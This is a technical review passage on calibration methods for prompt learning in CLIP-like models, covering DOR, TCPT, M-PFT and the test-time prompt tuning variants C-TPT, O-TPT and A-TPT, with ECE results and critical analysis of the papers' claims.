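Wang, Li and Wei propose penalising nouns that don't name any training class, instead of the base classes. They call these nouns outliers and the method dynamic outlier regularization (DOR).

The evidence for the change is that the gradient of KgCoOp's penalty mostly points against the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, while DOR's is nearly at right angles to it. The gradients of the corresponding terms in CoPrompt and PromptSRC also mostly point against the cross-entropy gradient. KgCoOp's conflict with the loss is expected because KgCoOp penalises movement of the same embeddings that training needs to move. The gradients alone don't establish that this conflict harms calibration.

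More direct evidence comes from Wang, Li and Wei, who replaced a growing share of the base classes in KgCoOp's penalty with outliers, from 10% to 100%. As the share of outliers grew, calibration improved on the base classes but hardly changed on the novel classes.

DOR takes its nouns from WordNet, a database of more than 150,000 English words. It first removes the names of the base classes. It then scores every remaining noun $o$ by its average similarity to the $n$ base classes, using zero-shot CLIP's text encoder:

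$$s(o)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(\psi(t_o),\psi(t_c)\bigr).$$

Here $t_o$ and $t_c$ are hand-written prompts that contain the noun and the class name, respectively. DOR keeps the 5,000 nouns with the highest scores. These include "airliner" and "jetliner" for FGVCAircraft and "sedan" for StanfordCars. Some choices fit less well, such as "photography" and "musical style" for the human actions of UCF101.

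At each training step, DOR draws a random batch of $B$ nouns from this set. It places each noun after the learned context vectors, giving the prompt $t'_o$, and compares the resulting text embedding with the zero-shot one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOR}}=1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\bigl(\psi(t'_{o_b}),\psi(t_{o_b})\bigr).$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOR}}$, with $\lambda=8$ for CoOp and $\lambda=2$ for the other methods. The penalty is zero when every sampled noun has the same embedding under the learned prompt as under the zero-shot prompt. DOR adds no computation at test time.

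DOR still constrains the base classes somewhat, because their embeddings depend on the same context vectors as those of the outliers. It can only work if the text encoder responds to the context differently depending on the noun that follows. This seems to happen on FGVCAircraft, where CoOp with DOR has logits and confidences similar to ordinary CoOp's on the base classes and to zero-shot CLIP's on the novel ones.

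### DOR's results on the 11 datasets

Wang, Li and Wei added DOR to nine methods. Three of them have not come up yet: DEPT combines a learned prompt with a linear classifier, TCP adds information about each class to the prompt, and PromptKD trains prompts to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. The table gives averages before and after adding DOR, in percent.

| Method | ECE, base | ECE, novel | Accuracy, novel |
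|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 → 2.67 | 14.58 → 6.49 | 61.74 → 72.01 |
| DEPT | 6.04 → 7.67 | 14.58 → 7.50 | 65.04 → 71.39 |
| CoCoOp | 3.60 → 4.22 | 6.14 → 4.02 | 72.47 → 74.59 |
| CoPrompt | 2.56 → 2.96 | 5.96 → 4.69 | 73.29 → 74.50 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 → 2.83 | 5.46 → 4.44 | 73.89 → 75.89 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 → 6.07 | 4.48 → 3.99 | 72.21 → 73.14 |
| PromptKD | 4.73 → 4.81 | 4.38 → 3.66 | 79.80 → 80.81 |
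| PromptSRC | 3.75 → 3.88 | 4.15 → 3.80 | – |
| TCP | 4.71 → 4.79 | 4.07 → 3.80 | – |

DOR lowers novel-class ECE for all nine methods. CoOp improves on 10 of the 11 datasets, and its ECE on SUN397 falls from 15.98% to 2.31%. Its ECE on FGVCAircraft is still 21.21% after DOR. Its average ECE of 6.49% is similar to the 7.00% that DAC achieved in separate runs, but DAC can't improve accuracy.

The claim that DOR breaks the trade-off holds only for CoOp, since base-class ECE rises for the other eight methods. The rise is less than half a point for all but CoCoOp and DEPT. CoOp may be the exception because without DOR it was slightly overconfident on the base classes, at least in the 2024 runs, while most other methods were underconfident. If DOR also lowers confidence slightly on the base classes, it would help CoOp and hurt the others.

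DOR gives CoOp a lower error than KgCoOp's penalty does on the base classes (2.67% against 5.82%) but a higher one on the novel classes (6.49% against 4.48%). DOR is therefore the better choice when both groups matter, and KgCoOp when novel classes matter most. DOR is also less sensitive to the penalty weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ for KgCoOp harms both accuracy and calibration on the base classes, while changing it for DOR has little effect there.

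Wang, Li and Wei also compared DOR with a temperature fitted on ImageNet after training. For CoOp, the temperature reduced novel-class ECE to 7.96% but raised base-class ECE to 8.25%. For KgCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC, it gave a lower novel-class ECE than DOR. But it worsened base-class calibration for all five methods they tested, as one would expect from a correction that lowers confidence everywhere.

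### Does DOR correct confidence or accuracy?

DOR raises CoOp's novel-class accuracy by 10.3 points and lowers its ECE by 8.1 points. The accuracy gain is enough to explain the whole drop in ECE. CoOp's mean confidence on the novel classes is at most 76.3%, as calculated earlier. If DOR left that confidence unchanged and raised accuracy to 72.0%, the model would be overconfident by at most 4.3 points on average, less than the 6.49% ECE that Wang, Li and Wei report with DOR.

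The ECE and accuracy figures don't show that average confidence fell, because it could be as high as 78.5% with DOR. The distributions on FGVCAircraft suggest that DOR lowers confidence on at least some datasets, but Wang, Li and Wei don't report average confidence for all 11 datasets.

The accuracy gains and ECE reductions are also similar in size for the other methods. CoCoOp's accuracy rises by 2.1 points and its ECE falls by the same amount. For CoPrompt, the changes are 1.2 and 1.3 points. MaPLe's accuracy rises by more than its ECE falls. On the standard datasets, DOR may improve calibration mainly by protecting the accuracy that prompt learning would otherwise lose.

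The results on PathMNIST, the set of colon-tissue images, are much better evidence that DOR lowers confidence. Wang, Li and Wei trained on five tissue types and tested on the other four. DOR cut CoOp's novel-class ECE from 61.28% to 14.99%, while accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 35.7%, so mean confidence must have fallen from around 90% to at most 51%. On the base classes, ECE fell from 1.56% to 1.25% and accuracy stayed high.

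Being close to zero-shot CLIP is less useful on these images because zero-shot CLIP is itself poorly calibrated on them, with an ECE of 29.80% on the base classes and 15.27% on the novel ones. DOR brings CoOp's novel-class calibration error back to about the zero-shot level, which most users would still not call calibrated. CoOp's novel-class accuracy also remains 9 points below zero-shot CLIP's.

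### Which words DOR needs

The nouns don't need to be closely related to the task. Wang, Li and Wei compared four choices for CoOp. The table gives the average ECE, in percent.

| Outliers | Base classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07 | 14.58 |
| Nouns most similar to the base classes | 2.68 | 7.09 |
| Random nouns | 2.80 | 7.33 |
| Nouns least similar to the base classes | 2.95 | 7.72 |
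| The true novel class names | 3.13 | 4.34 |

Random nouns provide almost all the benefit of carefully chosen ones. They differ by 0.24 points, less than the 0.60-point gap between the paper's two results for the default choice (7.09% here and 6.49% in the main comparison). Including words outside the training classes in the penalty matters more than which words are chosen.

Knowing the novel class names helps much more. Wang, Li and Wei treat this case as an upper bound, since the usual test assumes the names are unknown during training. In practice, someone might well know which classes they plan to add later, even without images of them, and DOR could then use those names directly.

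WordNet includes some of the novel classes, but this doesn't seem to give DOR much of an unfair advantage. Removing all novel class names from the outliers raised CoOp's novel-class ECE from 6.49% to 6.77% and MaPLe's from 4.44% to 4.51%.

Even ten outliers clearly improved calibration on the novel classes, but worsened it on the base classes. Adding more outliers helped until the gains levelled off. Drawing a new batch at every step also helped. When Wang, Li and Wei kept each batch for 1,000 steps, CoOp's novel-class ECE rose from 6.49% to 7.43%, which they attribute to overfitting. Replacing WordNet with CLIP's own vocabulary gave an ECE of 8.43%, and replacing it with short sentences from the database ConceptNet gave 8.37%.

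Choosing the nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity reduced CoOp's novel-class ECE to 4.74%. This result is harder to explain, because the two measures should select nearly the same nouns when embeddings have length one. Yet the change made a much larger difference than replacing similar nouns with random ones. Either the lengths of the embeddings matter, or results vary considerably between runs.

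### Shifted images

DOR also helps when the classes stay the same and the images change. For prompts trained on ImageNet, it lowered CoOp's average ECE on the four shifted datasets from 7.18% to 4.89%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 4.79%, and MaPLe's from 5.23% to 4.58%. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same, but ECE there rose slightly, from 1.10% to 1.64% for CoOp.

The improvement is somewhat surprising, because the model was trained on all the test classes and DOR penalises only other words. The penalty must affect the trained classes through the context vectors they share with the outliers. This is another sign that DOR restrains the base classes more than we would expect from its formula.

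Some of the improvement again comes from accuracy. Across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, CoOp's ECE fell by 3.3 points on average and its accuracy rose by 1.9. If CoOp's miscalibration on these datasets is mostly overconfidence, the accuracy gain accounts for a little over half of the improvement and lower confidence for the rest. On ImageNet-R, where CoOp was already well calibrated, DOR raised ECE from 0.80% to 1.58%, a side effect that SaLS also had.

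### Outliers for image encoders

A penalty on text embeddings has no effect on methods that change only the image side. For these methods, Wang, Li and Wei instead kept the embeddings of outlier images close to their zero-shot values. They took the images from the half of ImageNet's classes that differ most from the training classes. They tested this approach on four datasets with CLIP-Adapter and visual prompt tuning (VPT), which adds trainable vectors to the image encoder.

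Average novel-class ECE fell from 6.99% to 5.58% for VPT and from 6.71% to 5.14% for CLIP-Adapter. Base-class ECE fell by only about 0.1 points for both. Most of VPT's gain came from DTD, where ECE fell from 13.04% to 8.40%, but CLIP-Adapter improved on all four datasets. Image outliers are harder to obtain than words, especially for specialised tasks, and Wang, Li and Wei suggest generating the images with a diffusion model.

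## Shaping margins and angles during prompt learning

KgCoOp's penalty reduces overconfidence on novel classes but leaves the base classes underconfident. Two 2026 methods, TCPT from Sharifdeen and colleagues and M-PFT from Ahamed and colleagues, try to correct both errors. Each adds two terms to the training loss. One pushes competing classes apart to raise confidence on base classes, and the other keeps the text embeddings near their zero-shot arrangement to limit confidence on novel classes. Both methods help much more on novel classes than on base classes. The two papers share an author and most of their results for untreated models, so they are not independent tests.

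### TCPT's margin loss

The margin of a training image is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes:

$$m_i=z_{i,y_i}-\max_{j\neq y_i}z_{i,j}.$$

It is positive when the model classifies the image correctly. For a batch of $B$ images, TCPT adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\alpha\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}m_i+\beta\,\text{Var}(m_1,\dots,m_B),$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. The loss falls when the average margin grows and rises when the margins differ widely. Sharifdeen and colleagues intend the average to cure underconfidence on the base classes. The variance term should prevent erratic, very large margins, which they connect with overconfidence on novel classes.

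Differentiating the loss gives a push on each margin proportional to $\alpha-2\beta(m_i-\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the batch average. With TCPT's settings, the variance term doesn't stop this push from increasing a margin until the margin is 5 logits above the average. Nothing limits the average itself. If every margin in the batch grows by 1, the variance stays the same and the loss falls by 0.1, however confident the model already is. Cross-entropy, in contrast, pushes less as confidence grows. With two classes, its push on the margin is $1-p$, so for an image with an average margin, the new term pushes harder than cross-entropy once confidence passes 90%.

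The margin loss can worsen calibration on novel classes because they use the same context vectors as the training classes. The loss always favours the correct class on a labelled training image, but the vectors it produces can also widen the gaps between novel classes when the wrong class has the highest logit. Suppose there are two classes of aircraft, and the model gives the wrong one a logit 1 higher than the correct one. Its confidence in the wrong answer is 73%, and if training triples the gap, that confidence rises to 95%.

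The results of tuning $\alpha$ fit this account. On Caltech101, Food101 and DTD, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased novel-class ECE from 5.66% to 9.50%. Base-class ECE also rose, from 1.99% to 4.46%, perhaps because the model became overconfident.

Margin-based label smoothing, an older method that Sharifdeen and colleagues use as a baseline, limits large margins instead of rewarding them. With CoOp, it cut novel-class ECE from 12.45% to 9.66% but raised base-class ECE from 6.35% to 9.04%.

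### Matching the mean and spread of the text embeddings

TCPT's second term compares the learned text embeddings of the base classes with the zero-shot ones as two clouds of points. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the learned embeddings, and $\mu^{\text{zs}}$ and $\Sigma^{\text{zs}}$ for those of the zero-shot embeddings, the moment-matching loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mom}}=\|\mu-\mu^{\text{zs}}\|^2+\|\Sigma-\Sigma^{\text{zs}}\|_F^2.$$

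The last term sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The mean determines where the cloud is, and the covariance determines how far it spreads in each direction. Training minimises the sum of cross-entropy, the margin loss and 5 times the moment-matching loss.

KgCoOp's penalty ties each class to its own zero-shot embedding, whereas moment matching lets individual classes move as long as the mean and covariance of the embeddings stay the same. Sharifdeen and colleagues see this as an advantage because it leaves more room to adapt to the task. The constraint is also loose enough that two classes could swap embeddings without violating it. Cross-entropy would prevent such a swap for the base classes, but neither term constrains where individual novel classes end up.

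### What TCPT achieved with CoOp

With CoOp, TCPT reduced average base-class ECE from 6.35% to 2.93% and average novel-class ECE from 12.45% to 4.79%, over the 11 datasets.

TCPT's base-class result is less impressive than it looks because it improved on an unusually poor baseline. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 2.96%, although on a separately trained model that was more accurate than the untreated one (83.1% compared with 81.0%). In the 2024 runs by Wang and colleagues, CoOp had a base-class ECE of 2.95% without any correction.

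More than half of the base-class gain comes from FGVCAircraft, where ECE fell from 25.70% to 4.96%. Sharifdeen and colleagues cite this as a case of reduced underconfidence, but CoOp was probably overconfident there. Its accuracy was 35.2%, so its mean confidence would have been about 10% if it was underconfident or about 61% if it was overconfident, and 61% is much more plausible.

The evidence on novel classes is better. TCPT raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 69.3% but lowered ECE by 7.7 points, so most of the improvement in ECE must come from lower confidence. DOR's accuracy gain with CoOp, by contrast, was large enough to explain its whole improvement. Penalty, the loss that keeps logits within zero-shot limits, came close to TCPT on novel classes, with an ECE of 5.20%, but its ECE on base classes was 9.27%.

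Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested TCPT on three sets of tissue images with PLIP and QuiltNet, two image-text models for pathology. TCPT lowered average ECE from 11.12% to 7.09%. Penalty reached 7.11%, but its accuracy was 4 points lower. On one of the sets, PanNuke, TCPT still had an ECE of 12.40% with PLIP and 16.17% with QuiltNet.

### The margin loss on its own

In an ablation with MaPLe, the margin loss, one of TCPT's two terms, did not lower average ECE on novel classes when used alone. Sharifdeen and colleagues report, in both the table and the text, that it lowers ECE from 5.76% to 5.09%, but the ten values in that row of the table average 6.15%. The 5.76% baseline is an average over 11 datasets, including ImageNet, which the ablation leaves out. Without ImageNet, the baseline is also 6.15%.

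| Loss added to MaPLe | ECE, novel | Accuracy, novel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.15 | 75.6 |
| Margin loss | 6.15 | 75.7 |
| Margin loss and direct alignment | 5.17 | 74.7 |
| Margin loss and moment matching | 4.48 | 75.6 |

The figures are percentages averaged over the ten datasets, and the first two ECEs were recomputed. Direct alignment penalises the absolute difference between each learned embedding and its zero-shot counterpart.

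The average ECE was unchanged because large increases on some datasets offset large decreases on others. The margin loss raised ECE on Flowers102 from 11.67% to 15.76% and on DTD from 12.16% to 13.92%, but lowered it on EuroSAT from 11.68% to 6.01%. Without EuroSAT, the margin loss raised the average from 5.5% to 6.2%, which is consistent with the argument that wider margins increase overconfidence on new classes.

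Moment matching accounted for the whole improvement, with almost no change in accuracy. The ablation doesn't include moment matching without the margin loss, but a reliability diagram by Sharifdeen and colleagues shows this case for one dataset. The diagram's baseline values match MaPLe's on Flowers102. In the diagram, moment matching alone reduced ECE from 11.67% to 10.69% on the novel classes and from 4.28% to 4.06% on the base classes. With both terms, ECE fell to 10.07% and 3.45%, so the margin loss seems to help calibration once moment matching constrains the embeddings.

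### M-PFT's two angles

M-PFT adjusts the angles between text embeddings rather than the logits. Ahamed and colleagues define $\theta_{jk}$ as the angle between two classes' learned embeddings and $\theta_j$ as the angle between a class's learned and zero-shot embeddings. They attribute underconfidence on base classes to $\theta_{jk}$ being too small, and overconfidence on novel classes to $\theta_j$ being too large. They therefore train the prompt to increase the angular margin, $\theta_{jk}-\theta_j$.

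The min-max loss increases the angles between classes. For each of the $N$ base classes, it finds the other class whose embedding is most similar, and averages these similarities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{min-max}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{k\neq j}\cos(w_j,w_k).$$

If three classes have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, two have a nearest neighbour at 0.9 and the third has one at 0.7, so the loss is the average, 0.83. Lowering it moves each class away from its nearest neighbour. The loss is thus designed to increase text divergence, which Wang, Li and Wei blame for overconfidence on novel classes.

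The anchor loss is meant to prevent that side effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_j^2,\qquad \theta_j=\arccos\bigl(\cos(w_j,w_j^{\text{zs}})\bigr).$$

M-PFT's anchor loss is nearly the same as KgCoOp's penalty, although it uses angles instead of distances. KgCoOp's squared distance, $2-2\cos\theta_j$, is close to $\theta_j^2$ when the angle is small. Even at 24 degrees, about as far as embeddings moved on ImageNet without KgCoOp's penalty, the two differ by 1.5%. But KgCoOp multiplies its penalty by 8, while M-PFT multiplies the anchor loss by 1.4 and the min-max loss by 0.4.

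Ahamed and colleagues also block the gradient of the anchor loss with respect to the zero-shot embeddings, so that training moves the learned embeddings towards the zero-shot ones and not the reverse. This can matter only if the zero-shot embeddings depend on trainable parameters. A hand-written prompt passed through a fully frozen text encoder gives constant embeddings, so there is no gradient to block. MaPLe, which they use to test the idea, has trainable vectors inside its text encoder, so the zero-shot embeddings could change during training if the hand-written prompts pass through the same layers.

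M-PFT adds little training time. A batch took 0.057 seconds instead of 0.055 with MaPLe, and neither M-PFT nor TCPT adds computation at test time.

### Nine methods compared

Ahamed and colleagues tested M-PFT with nine prompt-learning methods. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, with CLIP over ten datasets, excluding ImageNet. The TCPT figures for the first seven methods are almost exactly those Sharifdeen and colleagues had published.

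| Method | Base, untreated | Base, TCPT | Base, M-PFT | Novel, untreated | Novel, TCPT | Novel, M-PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.82 | 2.98 | 2.94 | 12.63 | 5.06 | 4.75 |
| CoCoOp | 4.52 | 4.08 | 4.16 | 5.55 | 3.84 | 3.79 |
| KgCoOp | 6.37 | 5.80 | 5.94 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.72 |
| MaPLe | 3.29 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 6.18 | 4.48 | 4.08 |
| ProDA | 4.02 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 9.03 | 3.42 | 3.99 |
| ProGrad | 5.15 | 4.88 | 5.32 | 4.52 | 3.70 | 3.51 |
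| PromptSRC | 4.26 | 3.04 | 3.30 | 4.57 | 3.80 | 3.74 |
| HiCroPL | 3.81 | 3.23 | 3.16 | 3.69 | 4.03 | 3.71 |
| MMRL | 2.66 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 3.72 | 6.10 | 3.47 |
| Average | 4.54 | 3.73 | 3.85 | 5.98 | 4.21 | 3.86 |

TCPT and M-PFT do little to reduce underconfidence on the base classes. They lower KgCoOp's ECE there by only about half a percentage point, even though KgCoOp should benefit most because its error is large and mostly underconfidence. Its ECE on Flowers102 stays above 10% with both methods. When CoOp is excluded because of its unusually poor baseline, the average base-class ECE falls from 4.26% to 3.82% with TCPT and to 3.96% with M-PFT.

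On novel classes, M-PFT has a lower average ECE than TCPT, but most of the difference comes from MMRL. TCPT made MMRL's calibration much worse, largely on EuroSAT, where ECE rose from 8.96% to 23.83% and accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Without MMRL, the averages are nearly equal, at 3.91% for M-PFT and 3.98% for TCPT. M-PFT is safer in one respect, since the most it raised any method's novel-class average was 0.02 points, for HiCroPL.

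M-PFT also tends to raise accuracy on novel classes, from 74.1% to 75.3% on average, while TCPT leaves it at 74.1%. This gain can account for some of the drop in ECE. With ProDA, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and ECE fell by 5.0, so ProDA needn't have become less confident at all. CoOp's ECE fell by 7.9 points while its accuracy rose by only 3.4, so its confidence must have fallen too.

With SigLIP, M-PFT lowered average ECE on the novel classes from 4.31% to 3.69% and improved six of the nine methods, while TCPT left the average almost unchanged at 4.30%. M-PFT helped CoCoOp and CoOp the most, reducing ECE by about 2.1 points for each. CoOp's ECE was 6.94% originally, 4.87% with M-PFT and 7.35% with TCPT. Zero-shot SigLIP has an ECE of 3.22% on the same classes, so prompt learning still worsened calibration on average, even with M-PFT. On the base classes, M-PFT reduced average ECE only from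 2.75% to 2.54%.

Ahamed and colleagues also tested CoOp with smaller versions of CLIP. With ResNet-50, M-PFT lowered average ECE on novel classes to 4.96% and raised accuracy from 59.6% to 65.7%. They report an average ECE of 9.38% without M-PFT, but they probably dropped a digit in the DTD value, which they give as 5.47%. Sharifdeen and colleagues give it as 25.47%, and their values for the other nine datasets are the same. Using 25.47% raises the average without M-PFT to 11.38%. With ViT-B/32, ECE fell from 10.13% to 4.70% and accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

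On the four ImageNet datasets with covariate shift, M-PFT lowered MaPLe's average ECE from 3.19% to 2.03%, while TCPT reached 2.82%. Part of M-PFT's gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

These comparisons may make both methods look somewhat better than they are. Each group chose its loss weights using results on three of the test datasets, including their novel classes, for which someone adapting CLIP would normally have no labelled images.

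### Which of M-PFT's terms does the work?

Ahamed and colleagues trained MaPLe with each term separately and with both together. The table gives averages over the ten datasets, in percent.

| Loss added to MaPLe | ECE, base | Accuracy, base | ECE, novel | Accuracy, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 82.41 | 6.18 | 75.64 |
| Min-max | 2.49 | 81.74 | 6.80 | 72.06 |
| Anchor | 3.25 | 82.64 | 4.28 | 75.36 |
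| Both, without gradient blocking | 3.12 | 82.43 | 4.11 | 75.88 |
| Both, with gradient blocking | 2.80 | 82.38 | 4.08 | 76.10 |

The anchor accounts for most of the gain on novel classes. It didn't worsen MaPLe's calibration on the base classes, possibly because it has a smaller weight than KgCoOp's penalty, which did worsen base-class calibration in tests by Wang, Li and Wei.

The min-max loss gives the lowest base-class ECE, 0.80 points below the baseline. Accuracy is also 0.67 points lower, and when a model is underconfident, lower accuracy reduces ECE even if confidence stays the same. The effect on confidence is clearer on StanfordCars, where ECE falls from 7.25% to 3.60% while accuracy changes by only 0.2 points, so confidence must have risen.

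Adding the min-max loss to the anchor lowers ECE by 0.45 points on the base classes and 0.20 on the novel ones. If MaPLe's results vary between runs about as much as Ahamed and colleagues report for MMRL over three seeds, the difference between two novel-class averages has a standard error of nearly 0.2 points, and the improvement on novel classes could easily be chance. The base-class averages vary less, so the improvement there is probably real.

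Average base-class ECE across the ten datasets is 3.12% without gradient blocking and 2.80% with it, but the whole difference comes from EuroSAT, which has only 80 training images. On the other nine datasets, the average is 2.70% without blocking and 2.74% with it.

### How much does the angle limit confidence?

Ahamed and colleagues explain base-class underconfidence with a bound. The log-ratio of two classes' probabilities is the difference between their logits, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can't exceed the logit scale times the distance between their text embeddings:

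$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right|=\tau\,\bigl|v\cdot(w_j-w_k)\bigr|\le\tau\,\|w_j-w_k\|=2\tau\sin\frac{\theta_{jk}}{2}.$$

They argue that if training moves the embeddings of two classes closer together, the smaller distance limits how confident the model can be, even when the image is easy to classify.

The inequality is correct, but at CLIP's logit scale of 100 the cap is far too high to matter. The table shows what the cap allows with two classes.

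| Cosine between the two text embeddings | Angle | Largest logit gap | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 44.7 | over 99.9999% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14.1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 1.4 | 80.4% |

With a cosine of 0.99 between the embeddings, the model could still favour one class by more than a million to one. The bound keeps confidence below 95% only if the embeddings lie within about 1.7 degrees of each other. A model that is underconfident by a few points across a whole dataset is very unlikely to have reached this limit.

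Only a weaker claim remains, that smaller angles tend to produce smaller gaps. The actual gap is 100 times the distance between the text embeddings times the cosine of the angle between the image embedding and the line joining the text embeddings. If the distance halves and that angle stays the same, the gap halves and confidence drops. But training also turns the line towards the images, which can widen the gap even as the text embeddings move closer together. The distance alone therefore doesn't determine confidence, and Ahamed and colleagues themselves find only a weak correlation between the angular margin and ECE across datasets for the base classes.

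Their tests of different loss weights support the weaker claim better than the bound does. On Food101, Caltech101 and Flowers102, they kept the anchor's weight at 1.4 and raised the min-max weight from 0 to 1. Base-class ECE fell from 1.72% to 1.02%, while accuracy fell by only 0.14 points, so spreading the embeddings very probably raised confidence. This doesn't show that prompt learning had drawn them together, since spreading them would raise confidence whether or not it had.

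The explanation for novel classes relies on a similar bound. If a text embedding turns by an angle $\theta_j$, its logit can change by at most $2\tau\sin(\theta_j/2)$. The large scale supports the argument here, because even the small drift left under KgCoOp's penalty can change a logit by several units. But the bound limits only the size of the change, and drift may lower a logit as easily as raise it. The bound therefore explains how drift could disturb predictions on novel classes, and perhaps their accuracy, but not why the model should become overconfident.

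## Prompts tuned at test time without labels

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which dates from 2022, needs no labelled images, unlike the prompt-learning methods covered so far. It adjusts the prompt separately for each test image and discards the adjusted prompt after one use. TPT makes CLIP slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Several later methods reduce the overconfidence by spreading the text embeddings apart, but they lose much of the gain in accuracy.

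### How TPT tunes a prompt

TPT usually starts from the words "a photo of a". For each test image it makes 64 views, one close to the original and 63 with stronger random distortions. CLIP classifies every view, and TPT keeps the tenth of them with the lowest entropy, which are the ones CLIP is most certain about. It averages their class probabilities into a single prediction $\bar p$ and tunes the prompt to lower the entropy of that average:

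$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}}=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log \bar p_c.$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. TPT takes one gradient step, then classifies the original image with the new prompt. As with CoOp, only the text embeddings change.

### Why lower entropy brings overconfidence

The loss contains no label, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Take a single view and two classes, with a logit gap $g$ and a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-g})$ for the leading class. The entropy $H$ then changes with the gap as

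$$\frac{dH}{dg}=-g\,p\,(1-p).$$

This is negative whenever one class leads, so lowering the entropy widens the lead. The effect is strongest at a confidence of about 82%.

With several views of an image, TPT can lower the entropy of the average prediction by making the predictions for those views agree, which may explain its gain in accuracy. But it can also lower the entropy by making each existing prediction more confident.

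Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, found that entropy minimisation lowered the entropy of correct predictions by 0.50 on average and that of incorrect ones by 0.44. On DTD, a texture dataset, the incorrect predictions had a mean confidence of 61%.

TPT more than doubles CLIP's average calibration error. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, tested it on the 11 standard datasets, with all of a dataset's classes as candidates. With ViT-B/16, TPT raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% and average ECE from 4.43% to 11.6%. With ResNet-50, ECE rose from 5.61% to 11.7%. Since TPT gained accuracy, its extra error must come from added confidence, whereas CoOp's overconfidence on novel classes came largely from lost accuracy. ECE rose most on EuroSAT, from 7.4% to 21.5%, and fell slightly on Caltech101,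 where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident.

An experiment in *Bridging the Confidence Gap* supports this explanation. It kept the class that TPT predicted but replaced TPT's confidence with zero-shot CLIP's top confidence for the same image. This swap alone lowered ECE more than C-TPT did.

### C-TPT and the spread of text embeddings

Among hand-written prompts with similar accuracy, Yoon and colleagues noticed that the better calibrated ones tend to place the class names farther apart. They measure this with the average text feature dispersion, the mean distance of the text embeddings $w_c$ from their centre:

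$$\text{ATFD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\|w_c-\bar w\|,\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}w_c.$$

Among prompts within 3% of the best accuracy on a dataset, the correlation between dispersion and ECE averaged −0.76 for ViT-B/16 and −0.70 for ResNet-50. Prompts also rank similarly by dispersion on ImageNet and on other datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Someone without labels could therefore use dispersion to help choose a hand-written prompt.

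C-TPT adds this measure to TPT's objective, minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}}-\lambda\,\text{ATFD}$ with $\lambda=50$. With ViT-B/16, this reduced average ECE from 11.6% to 5.13%, still higher than zero-shot CLIP's, and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. ECE fell from 13.0% to 2.54% on UCF101 but stayed above 11% on DTD and EuroSAT.

Yoon and colleagues also fitted a temperature to TPT's outputs on labelled ImageNet images and applied it to the other datasets. C-TPT had a lower average calibration error than this method, without using labels for the correction. C-TPT helped less with PromptAlign, another test-time method, where it cut ECE only from 9.83% to 8.19%.

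It is less clear why dispersion should reduce overconfidence, especially since wider spacing seemed to increase overconfidence in supervised prompt learning. Yoon and colleagues observe that embeddings from well-calibrated prompts group by class, while those from poorly calibrated prompts group by prompt. This observation doesn't explain how the difference in grouping changes confidence.

### From distance to angles

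Dispersion around a centre doesn't guarantee that every class is far from the others. Suppose two unit-length class embeddings point north and two point south. Their centre is the origin, and all four lie at distance 1 from it, which is the largest possible average distance, yet each class coincides with another.

Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, therefore penalise the cosine similarity of every pair. If the rows of a matrix $E$ are the unit-length text embeddings, the added loss is

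$$\lambda\,\|EE^\top-I\|^2.$$

The entries of $EE^\top$ are the cosines between class embeddings, and subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes each class's similarity to itself. The loss is zero only when all the embeddings are at right angles to each other.

O-TPT lowered average ECE from C-TPT's 5.13% to 4.23% with ViT-B/16, and from 6.20% to 5.45% with ResNet-50. The DTD dataset accounts for about 40% of the reduction with ViT-B/16. On the four shifted ImageNet datasets, ECE fell from 5.82% to 4.88%, but accuracy also fell, from 59.6% to 57.8%, close to the zero-shot accuracy of 57.2%.

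To show that crowded text embeddings worsen calibration, Sharifdeen and colleagues split a flower dataset's images by how similar TPT's text embeddings were. TPT's ECE was 15.97% in the more crowded half and 9.45% in the other. But its accuracy was also 16 points lower in the crowded half, so those images may simply have been harder.

*A-TPT* replaces the penalty on all pairs with one on each class's nearest neighbour. With $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between two text embeddings, it maximises

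$$\text{AD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\ne i}\theta_{ij}.$$

M-PFT's min-max loss later used nearly the same idea with labelled images. In its own tests, A-TPT reached an average ECE of 2.61% with ViT-B/16 and 2.92% with ResNet-50. About half of its improvement over O-TPT with ViT-B/16 comes from EuroSAT, where ECE fell from 12.98% to 3.92%. On KatherColon, a set of colon-tissue images with nine classes, A-TPT cut the ECE of a tuned pathology model from 15.54% to 8.86%, while O-TPT cut it to 12.73%.

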